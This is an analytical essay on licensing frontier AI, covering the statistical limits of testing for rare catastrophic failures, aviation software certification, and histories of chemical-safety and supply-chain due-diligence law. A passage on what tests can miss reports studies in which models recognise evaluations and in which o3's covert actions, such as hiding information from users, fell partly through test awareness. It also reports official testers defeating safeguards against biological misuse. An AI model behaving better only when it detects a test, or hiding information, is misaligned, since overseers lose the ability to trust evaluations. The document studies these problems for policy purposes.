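A firm's success in preventing everyday accidents can be a poor guide to its risk of disaster. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel concluded that BP had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of a major explosion. Slips and burns happen often, so managers can see whether handrails and gloves reduce them. An explosion may require several faults at once, and if none of them has injured anyone yet, they won't show up in the injury rate.

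The same thing happened on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. On the day it exploded, killing 11 people, executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. Yet a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent of crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations (quoted in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran). The survey was a better warning than the injury record, although nobody could have used it to calculate the chance of a blowout.

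People who favour voluntary management could answer that companies will be more careful about a catastrophe because it might destroy them too. The difference between pollution and accidents in the chemical industry gives this some support. But even a manager who expects that a disaster would destroy the company has to believe it is likely enough to justify losing sales now. The owners of Piper Alpha and Fukushima each had a great deal to lose and a calculation that pointed to the danger, but they did not act in time.

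Companies can also correct their mistakes more easily when harms are frequent. A juice company with a poor plan soon has sick customers, but an AI developer could follow a poor plan for ten years, see no catastrophe and conclude that the plan was good. If voluntary management often disappoints even when companies get regular feedback, there is little reason to expect it to do better without any.

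Experience with AI will not soon show whether developers' own risk management prevents catastrophes. If each of five developers had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a better safety system halved that chance, the probability of no catastrophe over ten years would be about 95 per cent without the system and 97.5 per cent with it. A decade without disaster would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the system worked. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had records of 304 accidents from nearly 24,000 years of plant operation, and they could still estimate the effect only roughly.

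That arithmetic is equally a problem for supporters of licensing. They would have to point to what the licensing agency did along the way, such as delaying a release until the developer fixed a fault that independent testers could reproduce.

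## Whether catastrophic risk can be measured in advance

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a developer is careful, so a licensing authority would need other evidence to judge an application. Testing before release can't supply it for very rare failures, because the amount of testing required soon becomes impossible.

According to the statistical rule of three, if a product completes n trials without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. When np equals 3, that is about 5 per cent, so a product with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of completing all n trials without failing. Similarly, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a drug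 reaction that affects one person in 1,000.

Showing that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, gives the same figure, and 4.6 billion hours for 99 per cent confidence. They add that a failure, or almost any change to the software, would restart the count.

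### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether software engineers could get round this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies together would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten.

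Another approach is to measure how a program's failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs, then use a statistical model to project the trend forward. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure on each input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The model projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

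Software bugs that cause frequent errors are found first, so the ones that remain cause errors only rarely. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After seeing it run for t₀ hours without failure, this observer can reasonably give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving the next million.

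A more confident prediction needs other evidence, such as the record of the people and methods that produced the software, but that evidence is limited too. If a method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. Engineers could therefore build an extremely safe system without knowing how safe it was.

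Butler and Finelli found a partial exception. If a program receives only one input a day in service, but a tester can run ten inputs a second, the expected length of the test falls to 1.3 years. AI developers have some of this advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But the tester must still tell a safe answer from a dangerous one, and the test questions must resemble what people will ask after release.

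### What aviation does instead

Since manufacturers cannot test an airliner for 342,000 years, they rely on the failure analysis and duplicate systems described earlier. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on certifying aircraft systems, a calculation that meets the one-in-a-billion target is some evidence of safety but may not be enough. If an applicant cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic.

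These calculations suit parts that wear out, which software does not. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures when a particular combination of inputs occurs. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and lets manufacturers rely on a rigorous development process instead.

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, and the three lower main levels have 69, 62 and 26 (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). For example, engineers have to trace each requirement through the design and code to the tests. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, says the authority typically reviews the work at four stages, from planning to final certification. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't establish a failure rate,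 and Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C itself warns against inferring one.

Rushby and colleagues offer a hypothesis to test about why paperwork on how software was developed should make anyone confident in a flight. They propose that careful development gives engineers reason to believe the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If the engineers are justifiably 99 per cent sure of that, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the software will never cause a catastrophe, however long the fleet flies.

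The other 1 per cent still matters, and for that the authority relies on experience. On the first day, it needs only enough confidence for a few aircraft to fly for a few months, not for the whole life of the fleet. Their safe flights then support a larger fleet for the next few months. Building confidence this way can take decades. According to Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure in the Airbus A320 family would, by themselves, show only that the failure rate is probably no worse than one per 100 million hours.

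The results have been very good. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. This claim doesn't cover the 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what Boeing had specified but the specification itself was dangerous.

The safety analysis may also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example. Suppose 90 per cent of new airliner types have an accident on one flight in 10 million, as their manufacturers claim, but the other 10 per cent have one on one flight in 100. A passenger who cannot tell which type is which faces a risk of about 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so lowering the claimed accident rate would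 hardly reduce it. Strigini thinks regulators are right to ask for a backup argument that the risk would still be limited if the main argument failed.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that British nuclear guidelines dealt with the same doubt by never letting operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever their evidence. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate protection. An AI regulator could likewise cap the reliability that a developer may claim for any one filter.

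At the extreme, then, aviation licensing depends on much the same kind of evidence as due diligence: evidence of how carefully a company has worked. In licensing, however, the regulator judges that evidence. Under the European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a manufacturer may propose another method of assuring its software, but the method must give equivalent safety and the agency must approve it. A manufacturer that fails to persuade the agency cannot sell the aircraft.

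### Numerical thresholds for AI

Most frontier developers set thresholds for what a model can do, without stating a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Careful people could easily disagree about whether an increase is significant. An internal advisory group approves the scenarios behind the threshold, and OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to having outsiders validate them.

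In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which a developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a model should go ahead.

Levy and Perl want an authority to set and enforce an acceptable failure rate, and to specify the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound does not exceed the acceptable rate. Separating these steps is useful because the company no longer decides how much danger the public should accept.

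The test makes many small changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian, and records how close each change brings the system to a wrong answer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often errors would occur without waiting to see one. The estimate is not guaranteed when the scores don't follow that curve, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is often the case when the test adds typing errors to text for language models. In one such case the test still estimated reliability at 94.44 per cent, close to the true figure of 94.61. But that system was failing about once in 18 attempts, and an estimate of that precision could not confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

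Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, though they did not certify a real one. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples it needs. For an error margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take roughly 73,000 years. The scheme may well work for more modest targets, but it is still subject to the limit that the 1993 papers described.

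It also excludes deliberate misuse, which is the only danger in the pathogen case. The FAA's definition of the external events that aircraft designers must consider likewise leaves out sabotage. Unlike lightning, an attacker can search for the weakest point and try one trick after another until a filter fails.

Tests of language models have so far measured only failure rates much higher than one in a billion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considered eight sets of safety tests and concluded that such tests are adequate for harmful behaviour that occurs about once in 100 answers, but not for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. The test questions also differed measurably from ordinary conversations, and the study could not determine how far they differed from the questions attackers would ask.

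Much larger tests are possible where a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems, using on the order of a million samples. Even when a model made no mistakes, its true failure rate could have been about five in a million. At that rate, a service that answered 100 million such questions a day would make about 500 mistakes a day. Mathematics is also easy to mark because every problem has a known answer. Experts would have to judge whether a million answers about virology would help an attacker, and they may disagree.

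Small tests can be misleading. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put each question to several models three times. The worst model gave unsafe or otherwise faulty answers about 32 per cent of the time, yet roughly two-thirds of the questions produced no failures. If a question draws a dangerous answer one time in ten, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that three attempts will all miss it, but an attacker can ask it 50 times.

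Before licensing a widely used model, a regulator might need evidence that an attempt to misuse it would be extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government would tolerate one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and people made a million serious attempts to misuse the model each year. The average attempt could then have at most a one-in-10-billion chance of causing the catastrophe. No test of the model could demonstrate that directly. The developer would have to argue that several barriers together make the risk that low, including barriers outside its control, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials and growing a pathogen.

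### What tests of a model can miss

All these calculations depend on a product behaving the same way in the test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

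There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting a test.

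Daniels and Tudor describe the same statistical problem in ordinary software. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. More hours of testing in the wrong conditions would not have exposed the fault. To avoid this problem with an AI model, a tester would need to make the test indistinguishable from real use, or show that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

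The most capable models can also exceed the range that tests measure reliably. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which stated in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Tests cannot distinguish between two models that complete nearly every task, so a regulator would have the least precise measurements for the applicants it had most reason to examine.

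Even an accurate measure of a model's capability captures only part of the risk. Suppose a trial showed that a model raises a determined beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If one such person tries every ten years, the model adds about 0.0009 successful attempts a year. If ten people try each year, it adds 0.09, which is 100 times as many. Testers cannot learn from the model how many people will try. Intelligence agencies may have a better idea, but their estimates would also be uncertain, and more or fewer people might try once a suitable model was available.

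### What official testers can establish

Government testers can still learn a lot about how well a model's safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it had examined. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

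This is useful evidence for a licensing decision. The testers can prove that a particular safeguard fails, since one reproducible way past it is enough. They can also compare two versions of a safeguard and check whether a repair works. They may have access to classified information about threats and, unlike an evaluator paid by the developer, they do not depend on the result for their next contract.

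But such tests are much less conclusive when they find no weakness. If the institute's experts had found none after 100 hours, an attacker with a new idea might still have found one on the first day. Regulators also cannot convert seven hours of expert work into a probability that a stranger will succeed. Official tests can therefore give strong grounds for refusing a licence, but only moderate grounds for granting one.

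A regulator could still write standards that can be checked with the available evidence. It could require that independent experts fail to defeat the safeguards within a fixed amount of work, that no single failed filter gives access to dangerous help, and that the developer release the model first to a limited group. These standards would leave the total risk unknown, much as DO-178C leaves the failure rate of software unknown. They would also have less experience behind them than aviation's methods, which can be checked against decades of flights. Aircraft engineers can trace what their code does to a written requirement, which AI developers usually cannot do because a model's behaviour comes from training.

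Limited release helps only with dangers that appear early and on a small scale, and an AI model's first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

### Who should bear the doubt

Opponents of licensing can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to write a proper standard for catastrophic AI risk. If the law demanded proof that the risk was as low as one in a million, no developer could provide it. If it demanded "adequate" safety, officials would have to guess, and their guesses might reflect political pressure or the mood after a recent accident. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts that anyone can estimate these risks support this view. On this argument, governments should improve the tests first and require licences later.

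Supporters of licensing argue that a company should have to show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably small before exposing everyone to it, and that being unable to show this is a reason to refuse permission. They compare this to nuclear power, where a company would not be allowed to open a reactor whose safety could not be assessed.

The lack of statistical proof is not enough to rule out a licensing system or a product. No test could show that a new aircraft's software met the one-in-a-billion target, but the authorities wrote a standard around the evidence that manufacturers could produce, and they refused aircraft that lacked it. If either argument had been applied literally, modern airliners would have stayed on the ground, because the authorities would have had no standard under the first and manufacturers would have had no permission under the second.

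When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that withholding a model would cost society $20 billion in lost benefits, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Counting only money, release is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2 per cent. If competent experts put the chance anywhere between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and no available test can narrow the range, the calculation cannot show whether release is worthwhile. The model would then be released if an authority had to prove it too dangerous, but withheld if the developer had to prove it safe enough.

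There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the test records and the staff who produced both, so it can usually reduce the doubt more easily than anyone else. It will also look harder for evidence if doubt delays the release than if the release can go ahead anyway. Finally, the authority can reverse a mistaken refusal the next year, but it cannot undo a pandemic that results from a mistaken approval. Refusals can also cause deaths, for example by delaying medical research, so this last reason applies only where the possible harm is far larger than the benefit of going ahead now.

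A regulator can place the burden of proof on the developer for one question at a time, without requiring it to disprove every imaginable danger. Under the FAA's rule on independent failures, the applicant has to show that no event is likely to disable both systems, so the FAA doesn't have to find such an event itself. An AI regulator could similarly assume that one trick defeats every filter until the developer shows otherwise, or discount good test results until the developer shows that the model did not behave well merely because it detected a test.

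Most models would probably meet such a burden easily. If experts have tried hard to get a model to help with a dangerous biological task and it is still no more useful than a search engine, the regulator has reasonable grounds to approve it, though it would have to reassess the model if the developer added new tools. The burden would matter most for models like the one in the pathogen case, where tests have already found a warning sign. The regulator could refuse general release of such a model and state what it would need to approve it, such as a controlled trial with volunteers or safeguards that withstand a longer attack by experts.

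But if no obtainable evidence would satisfy the regulator, developers cannot meet the burden of proof, and the licence requirement is in effect a ban. A ban may be justified for some capabilities, but the legislature should then enact it openly.

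## Whether voluntary diligence delays law: chemicals and supply chains

Only a legislature can ban a capability or place a binding burden of proof on developers, so it matters whether voluntary diligence makes legislation more or less likely. Critics fear that voluntary action by an industry will forestall binding law by removing or weakening the pressure for it. Defenders expect voluntary standards to prepare for binding law by establishing what it should contain. Chemical manufacturers and companies with international supply chains have both had voluntary standards long enough for these claims to be compared with the laws that followed.

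### How voluntary action can keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard economic model of how companies forestall laws. People who want a law must first learn about the problem, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. They will do so only if the law would be worth more to them than the campaign. Companies can therefore avoid the law by cleaning up just enough that the further improvement it would bring is not worth campaigning for.

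Suppose an industry's pollution does $100 million of damage to nearby residents. A law would end the pollution at a cost of $60 million to the companies, but the residents would have to spend $30 million to get it passed. If the companies did nothing, the residents would campaign, because the law would leave them $70 million better off. If the companies voluntarily removed slightly more than 70 per cent of the pollution, the residents would not campaign, because a law would then save them less than the $30 million needed to pass it. If every unit of pollution cost the same to remove, the companies would spend about $42 million instead of $60 million.

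The residents are no worse off in this example, since they suffer just under $30 million of damage instead of spending $30 million on a campaign. The companies save about $18 million. Forestalling therefore leaves society better off, even though more pollution remains than under the law. Critics need to show that the public lost by it, not only that an industry acted to avoid regulation.

How much the companies must do depends on how easily the public can organise. If the campaign cost $90 million, the companies could avoid it by removing just over 10 per cent of the pollution. Maxwell and colleagues found that growing membership of conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation, led companies to reduce their toxic releases. This supports the claim that a threat makes companies act, but does not show that their action prevented a law.

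The welfare result also depends on people knowing how much the companies have done. If the residents believed the companies had removed 70 per cent of the pollution when they had removed only 20, they would give up a law worth $80 million to them to save $30 million. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes this condition and adds that voluntary action may bring smaller benefits than government regulation. Residents can check a factory's emissions more easily than an AI developer's effect on the chance of a pandemic, so the condition is harder to meet for catastrophic risk. The people harmed must also be able to campaign for a law, which is harder for garment workers in Dhaka, who cannot vote in Germany.

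Later models reach less favourable conclusions. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time. When the regulator is active, a company regulates itself to avoid public rules, while activists use boycotts to make public rules more likely. The journal version concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. That trade-off may be acceptable for harms that can be compensated later, but a catastrophe during the delay could do permanent damage.

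Companies may also influence the rules against which their voluntary efforts are judged. In de Bettignies and Robinson's model, some companies lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. Corporate responsibility in this model can raise or lower welfare, depending on how costly it is to capture the political process.

### How a voluntary standard can lead to a law

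A voluntary standard can make legislation easier in at least three ways. It supplies definitions, so legislators need not invent a meaning for "due diligence" or "process hazard". It trains people inside and outside companies who can later write the rules and check compliance. And some companies that follow the standard will want the law to impose the same costs on their competitors.

Suppose one clothing company spends €3 million a year checking its suppliers, while a rival spends nothing. A law requiring such checks might cost the first company another €200,000 in paperwork and its rival €3.2 million. The first company has a commercial reason to support the law, and politicians can cite its support when other companies say the checks are impossible.

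But the same company would have much less reason to support a law that required more than the company was already doing. If a licence could stop it from selling its own products, its advantage over the rival might disappear. The companies that help to pass a law may therefore also limit what it requires.

A voluntary programme can both delay a law and help prepare it. For example, it might delay a law for ten years and then supply most of the wording after a scandal. If the statute uses the programme's language, that shows the programme influenced the law, but not whether the law would have come sooner or been stricter without it.

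### Testing the effect on voters, activists and officials

Voluntary action by companies can forestall a law only if it makes people want the law less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation society. The experiments examined how each group responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes, including some that every company in an industry had joined.

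Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The activists' response is the most striking, because they care about the subject and might be expected to distrust a company's promises. The officials' response matters because they can affect regulation directly. The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part, which suggests that a trade association has a political reason to make its programme compulsory for members, as the American chemical industry did with Responsible Care.

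The effect of such a shift on legislation depends on how much support a law already had. A fall of ten percentage points would end a majority if 55 per cent of voters wanted the law, but would leave a comfortable one if 80 per cent did. Survey experiments also measure opinions, whereas passing a law takes votes, parliamentary time and a government willing to act. In a real dispute, campaigners would reply that the programme was too weak, and an accident could quickly change people's minds. Malhotra and colleagues think their results show the limits as well as the power of private regulation as a political strategy.

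Few studies have directly tested whether private schemes change what voters want, and *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* calls the experiments a notable exception. The closest related evidence is a set of six experiments on support for a carbon tax, reported by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein in 2019. People supported the tax less when they could also choose a scheme that enrolled households in green electricity by default. This effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the scheme would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

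Those experiments tested a mild government policy rather than a company's promise, so they do not replicate the earlier study. But they suggest that a modest measure reduces support for a law partly because people overestimate what the measure achieves. If so, independent figures on a voluntary programme's results might make the programme less likely to forestall a law, without ending it.

### Chemical safety after Bhopal

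The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 alarmed Americans partly because Union Carbide made the same chemical, methyl isocyanate, at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical at that plant sent more than 100 people to hospital. The Canadian chemical industry started Responsible Care the same year, but American companies did not yet have a comparable programme when Congress first acted.

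In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required companies to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals and their yearly toxic releases, and local committees to plan for accidents. It did not set safety rules for running a plant. In 1988 American companies adopted their own version of Responsible Care through their trade association, partly in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation.

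Voluntary diligence by chemical companies did not prevent a federal law on accidents. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, and another at an ARCO plant near Houston killed 17 in July 1990. That November, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The amendments gave plants that handled extremely hazardous substances a general duty to identify hazards, maintain a safe facility and limit the consequences of any release. They also created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents and instructed two agencies to write detailed rules.

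The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process-safety rule in February 1992. Companies with large enough quantities of listed chemicals must study how their processes could fail, keep equipment in working order, review changes before making them, investigate incidents and audit their own compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency took until 1996 to issue a similar rule protecting people outside the plant, and companies had until June 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal, to comply.

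Much of the 1992 rule came from work that the industry and its engineers had already done. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded a centre for process safety in 1985. Organization Resources Counselors, a consultancy to large companies, sent OSHA a recommended standard in 1988, and the American Petroleum Institute published its own in January 1990. OSHA drew on these texts. This is good evidence that voluntary work prepared the way for the rule, although that work included engineers' guidance and petroleum standards as well as Responsible Care.

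The new duties required a plant manager to do a hazard analysis and act on its findings, but not to get OSHA's approval before starting production. Legislators had a stricter model in the European Community, which had required safety reports from its most dangerous chemical sites since 1982, following an accident at Seveso in Italy. A 1996 revision required authorities to examine the report before a new site began operating, and let them forbid it to open if its precautions were seriously deficient. Responsible Care operated in Europe too, so it alone cannot explain why American law did not require prior review.

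Stronger evidence that voluntary diligence can forestall law comes from the period after September 11, 2001, when politicians worried that terrorists might attack chemical plants. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would have made companies consider safer chemicals and processes. The industry's trade association, which had just added a security code to Responsible Care, opposed the bill, and the full Senate never voted on it. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security authority over security at high-risk plants, but barred it from rejecting a company's plan merely because the plan lacked a particular measure.

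The industry also lobbied intensively, so nobody can say how much the voluntary code contributed to the bill's failure. Still, the contrast with 1990 fits the theory, because fatal explosions kept up the pressure for a law on accidents, whereas no attack on an American chemical plant followed the 2001 attacks.

### Supply chains from the 2003 Norms to the EU directive

The supply-chain history began with a proposal for binding rules, the draft Norms on companies' human-rights duties, which a group of UN experts approved in August 2003. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers campaigned against the Norms, preferring voluntary initiatives. In April 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that the draft had no legal standing. The Guiding Principles cannot have caused this failure, because they came in 2011.

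The Principles may have had more influence on the next attempt. In 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Council to begin negotiations on a binding treaty, against the votes of the United States and the Council's EU members, which argued that the project would undermine support for the voluntary Principles. The German government now supports continuing the talks, according to the parliamentary notice *UN-Abkommen für Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte* (Bundestag, 2026). But a week of negotiations in October 2026 ended without agreement, and *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that Gulf states want to keep environmental rules out of the treaty.

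National laws came faster, starting with France's. The Rana Plaza collapse in 2013 strengthened a French campaign for a law, which parliament passed in 2017. It covers companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees in the country or 10,000 worldwide. If a company neglects its vigilance plan, victims can sue for damage that proper vigilance would have prevented. The Constitutional Council struck down the fines before the law took effect, because parliament had defined the duties too vaguely to punish companies for breaching them.

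Germany tried a voluntary period first and stated in advance what would count as failure. Its 2016 action plan on the Guiding Principles set a target for at least half of all companies with more than 500 employees to have introduced due diligence by 2020. The government said it would consider legislation if companies missed the target. Its final survey found that between 13 and 17 per cent met the standard, and the Bundestag passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021.

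The German experience supports both theories. The voluntary period gave companies about four years without a law, but its failure was measured, which gave supporters of legislation evidence that was hard to dismiss. Some diligent companies wanted their competitors bound by law, and in December 2019, 42 companies, including Tchibo and Ritter Sport, publicly called for a German due-diligence law. But they did not speak for German business as a whole, since the main business associations opposed the German and European rules from the start, according to *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes*, an opinion piece in the left-wing daily taz.

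In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive, which sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. The EU adopted it in June 2024, after governments raised the company-size thresholds. It would have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover. It followed the voluntary steps closely, but added public supervision, fines and a right for victims to claim compensation.

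### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the Commission proposed to simplify the directive. The EU first postponed it by a year, and on 16 December 2025 the European Parliament approved a much narrower version. *Änderungen an der CSDDD durch das Omnibus-Paket*, a guide from the German professional publisher Haufe, describes the changes, which limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to transpose the directive, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

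The revision removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability and the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. It also capped fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and required regular reviews of business partners every five years instead of every year, with extra reviews when needed. Haufe cites an estimate by Misereor, a Catholic aid organisation, that the number of German companies covered will fall from 2,700 to 120. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number at 150. On either figure, about 95 per cent of the German companies that the 2024 directive would have covered are now exempt.

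| Law | Companies covered | Penalties and liability | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2017 | At least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Court orders and damages | 2017, in stages |
| Germany, 2021 | At least 3,000 employees in Germany at first, then 1,000 | Fines of up to 2 per cent of turnover for large companies; no new civil liability | 2023, and 2024 for the smaller companies |
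| EU directive, 2024 version | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | National fines with a maximum of at least 5 per cent of turnover; civil liability | 2027, in stages |
| EU directive, narrowed version | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover | Fines capped at 3 per cent; no EU-wide civil liability | 26 July 2029 |

Direct lobbying explains this retreat better than forestalling does. The taz commentary reports that ExxonMobil, Chevron and Koch Industries wrote to the German economy minister, Katherina Reiche, asking her to get rid of the directive or, failing that, to secure the €1.5 billion threshold. Supporters of the narrower version mainly argued that the rules cost companies too much, not that voluntary diligence had made them unnecessary. Other companies, including Nestlé, Unilever and Primark, jointly asked the Commission in January 2025 not to reopen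 the directive, in which they had already invested. Their support helped to defend the law but did not save its original scope.

Germany's own law is still in force but is getting weaker. The Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2026) describes a government bill that would keep companies' diligence duties but abolish their duty to report on them and punish only serious breaches. The Bundestag first debated the bill in January 2026. In July the governing parties agreed to adopt the EU thresholds unchanged, although van Rinsum notes that the directive has a clause meant to stop countries from using it to weaken existing laws. Parliament had not voted on the bill by 19 August, when ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* appeared.

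Enforcement has weakened without a vote. ZDFheute found that the responsible agency's supply-chain department had filled 83 of its 101 posts and used only 38 of those to check companies. In an internal letter, the economy ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work. A government can therefore greatly reduce the effect of a diligence law without changing its text. The same could happen to a licensing law, but an understaffed licensing agency would usually delay companies' products, giving the companies a reason to complain.

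In Switzerland, a milder law has taken the place of a stricter one, much as a voluntary programme might. In 2020 a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad narrowly won the popular vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Weaker duties on reporting, child labour and minerals from conflict areas took effect instead. Campaigners submitted a second proposal in 2025, after collecting the signatures in record time, according to cash's *Kritik am Gegenvorschlag zur Konzernverantwortungsinitiative*. The government responded with its own bill, which it adopted in 2026. Blick's *Konzernverantwortung* reports that ministers first softened the bill's rules on diligence, reporting and liability after business associations objected.

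The Swiss government openly presents its bill as an alternative to the stricter proposal. Campaigners told the news outlet cash that the government had given in to corporate lobbying, while the pro-business FDP thinks even this bill will destroy jobs. A government that wanted to avoid licensing AI could likewise offer a modest reporting law, and voters might accept it for the same reason they accept an industry's promises.

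### Why the laws kept a duty of effort

The voluntary standards shaped the content of the later laws in both industries. The German act follows the Guiding Principles from risk analysis and prevention to complaints and reporting. Its official explanation says companies must make an effort but need not guarantee success. The EU directive likewise describes its main duties as obligations of means, also called obligations of conduct. Neither law requires a company to get permission before buying from a new supplier.

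This might be because the voluntary standard limited what legislators thought was possible, and also because licensing would suit supply chains badly. A large retailer may buy from thousands of factories in dozens of countries, and German officials have no right to inspect a workshop in Pakistan. There were also too many chemical plants to approve one by one. Frontier AI has few developers, so the absence of licensing in the earlier cases does not show that an AI law based on voluntary diligence would also lack it.

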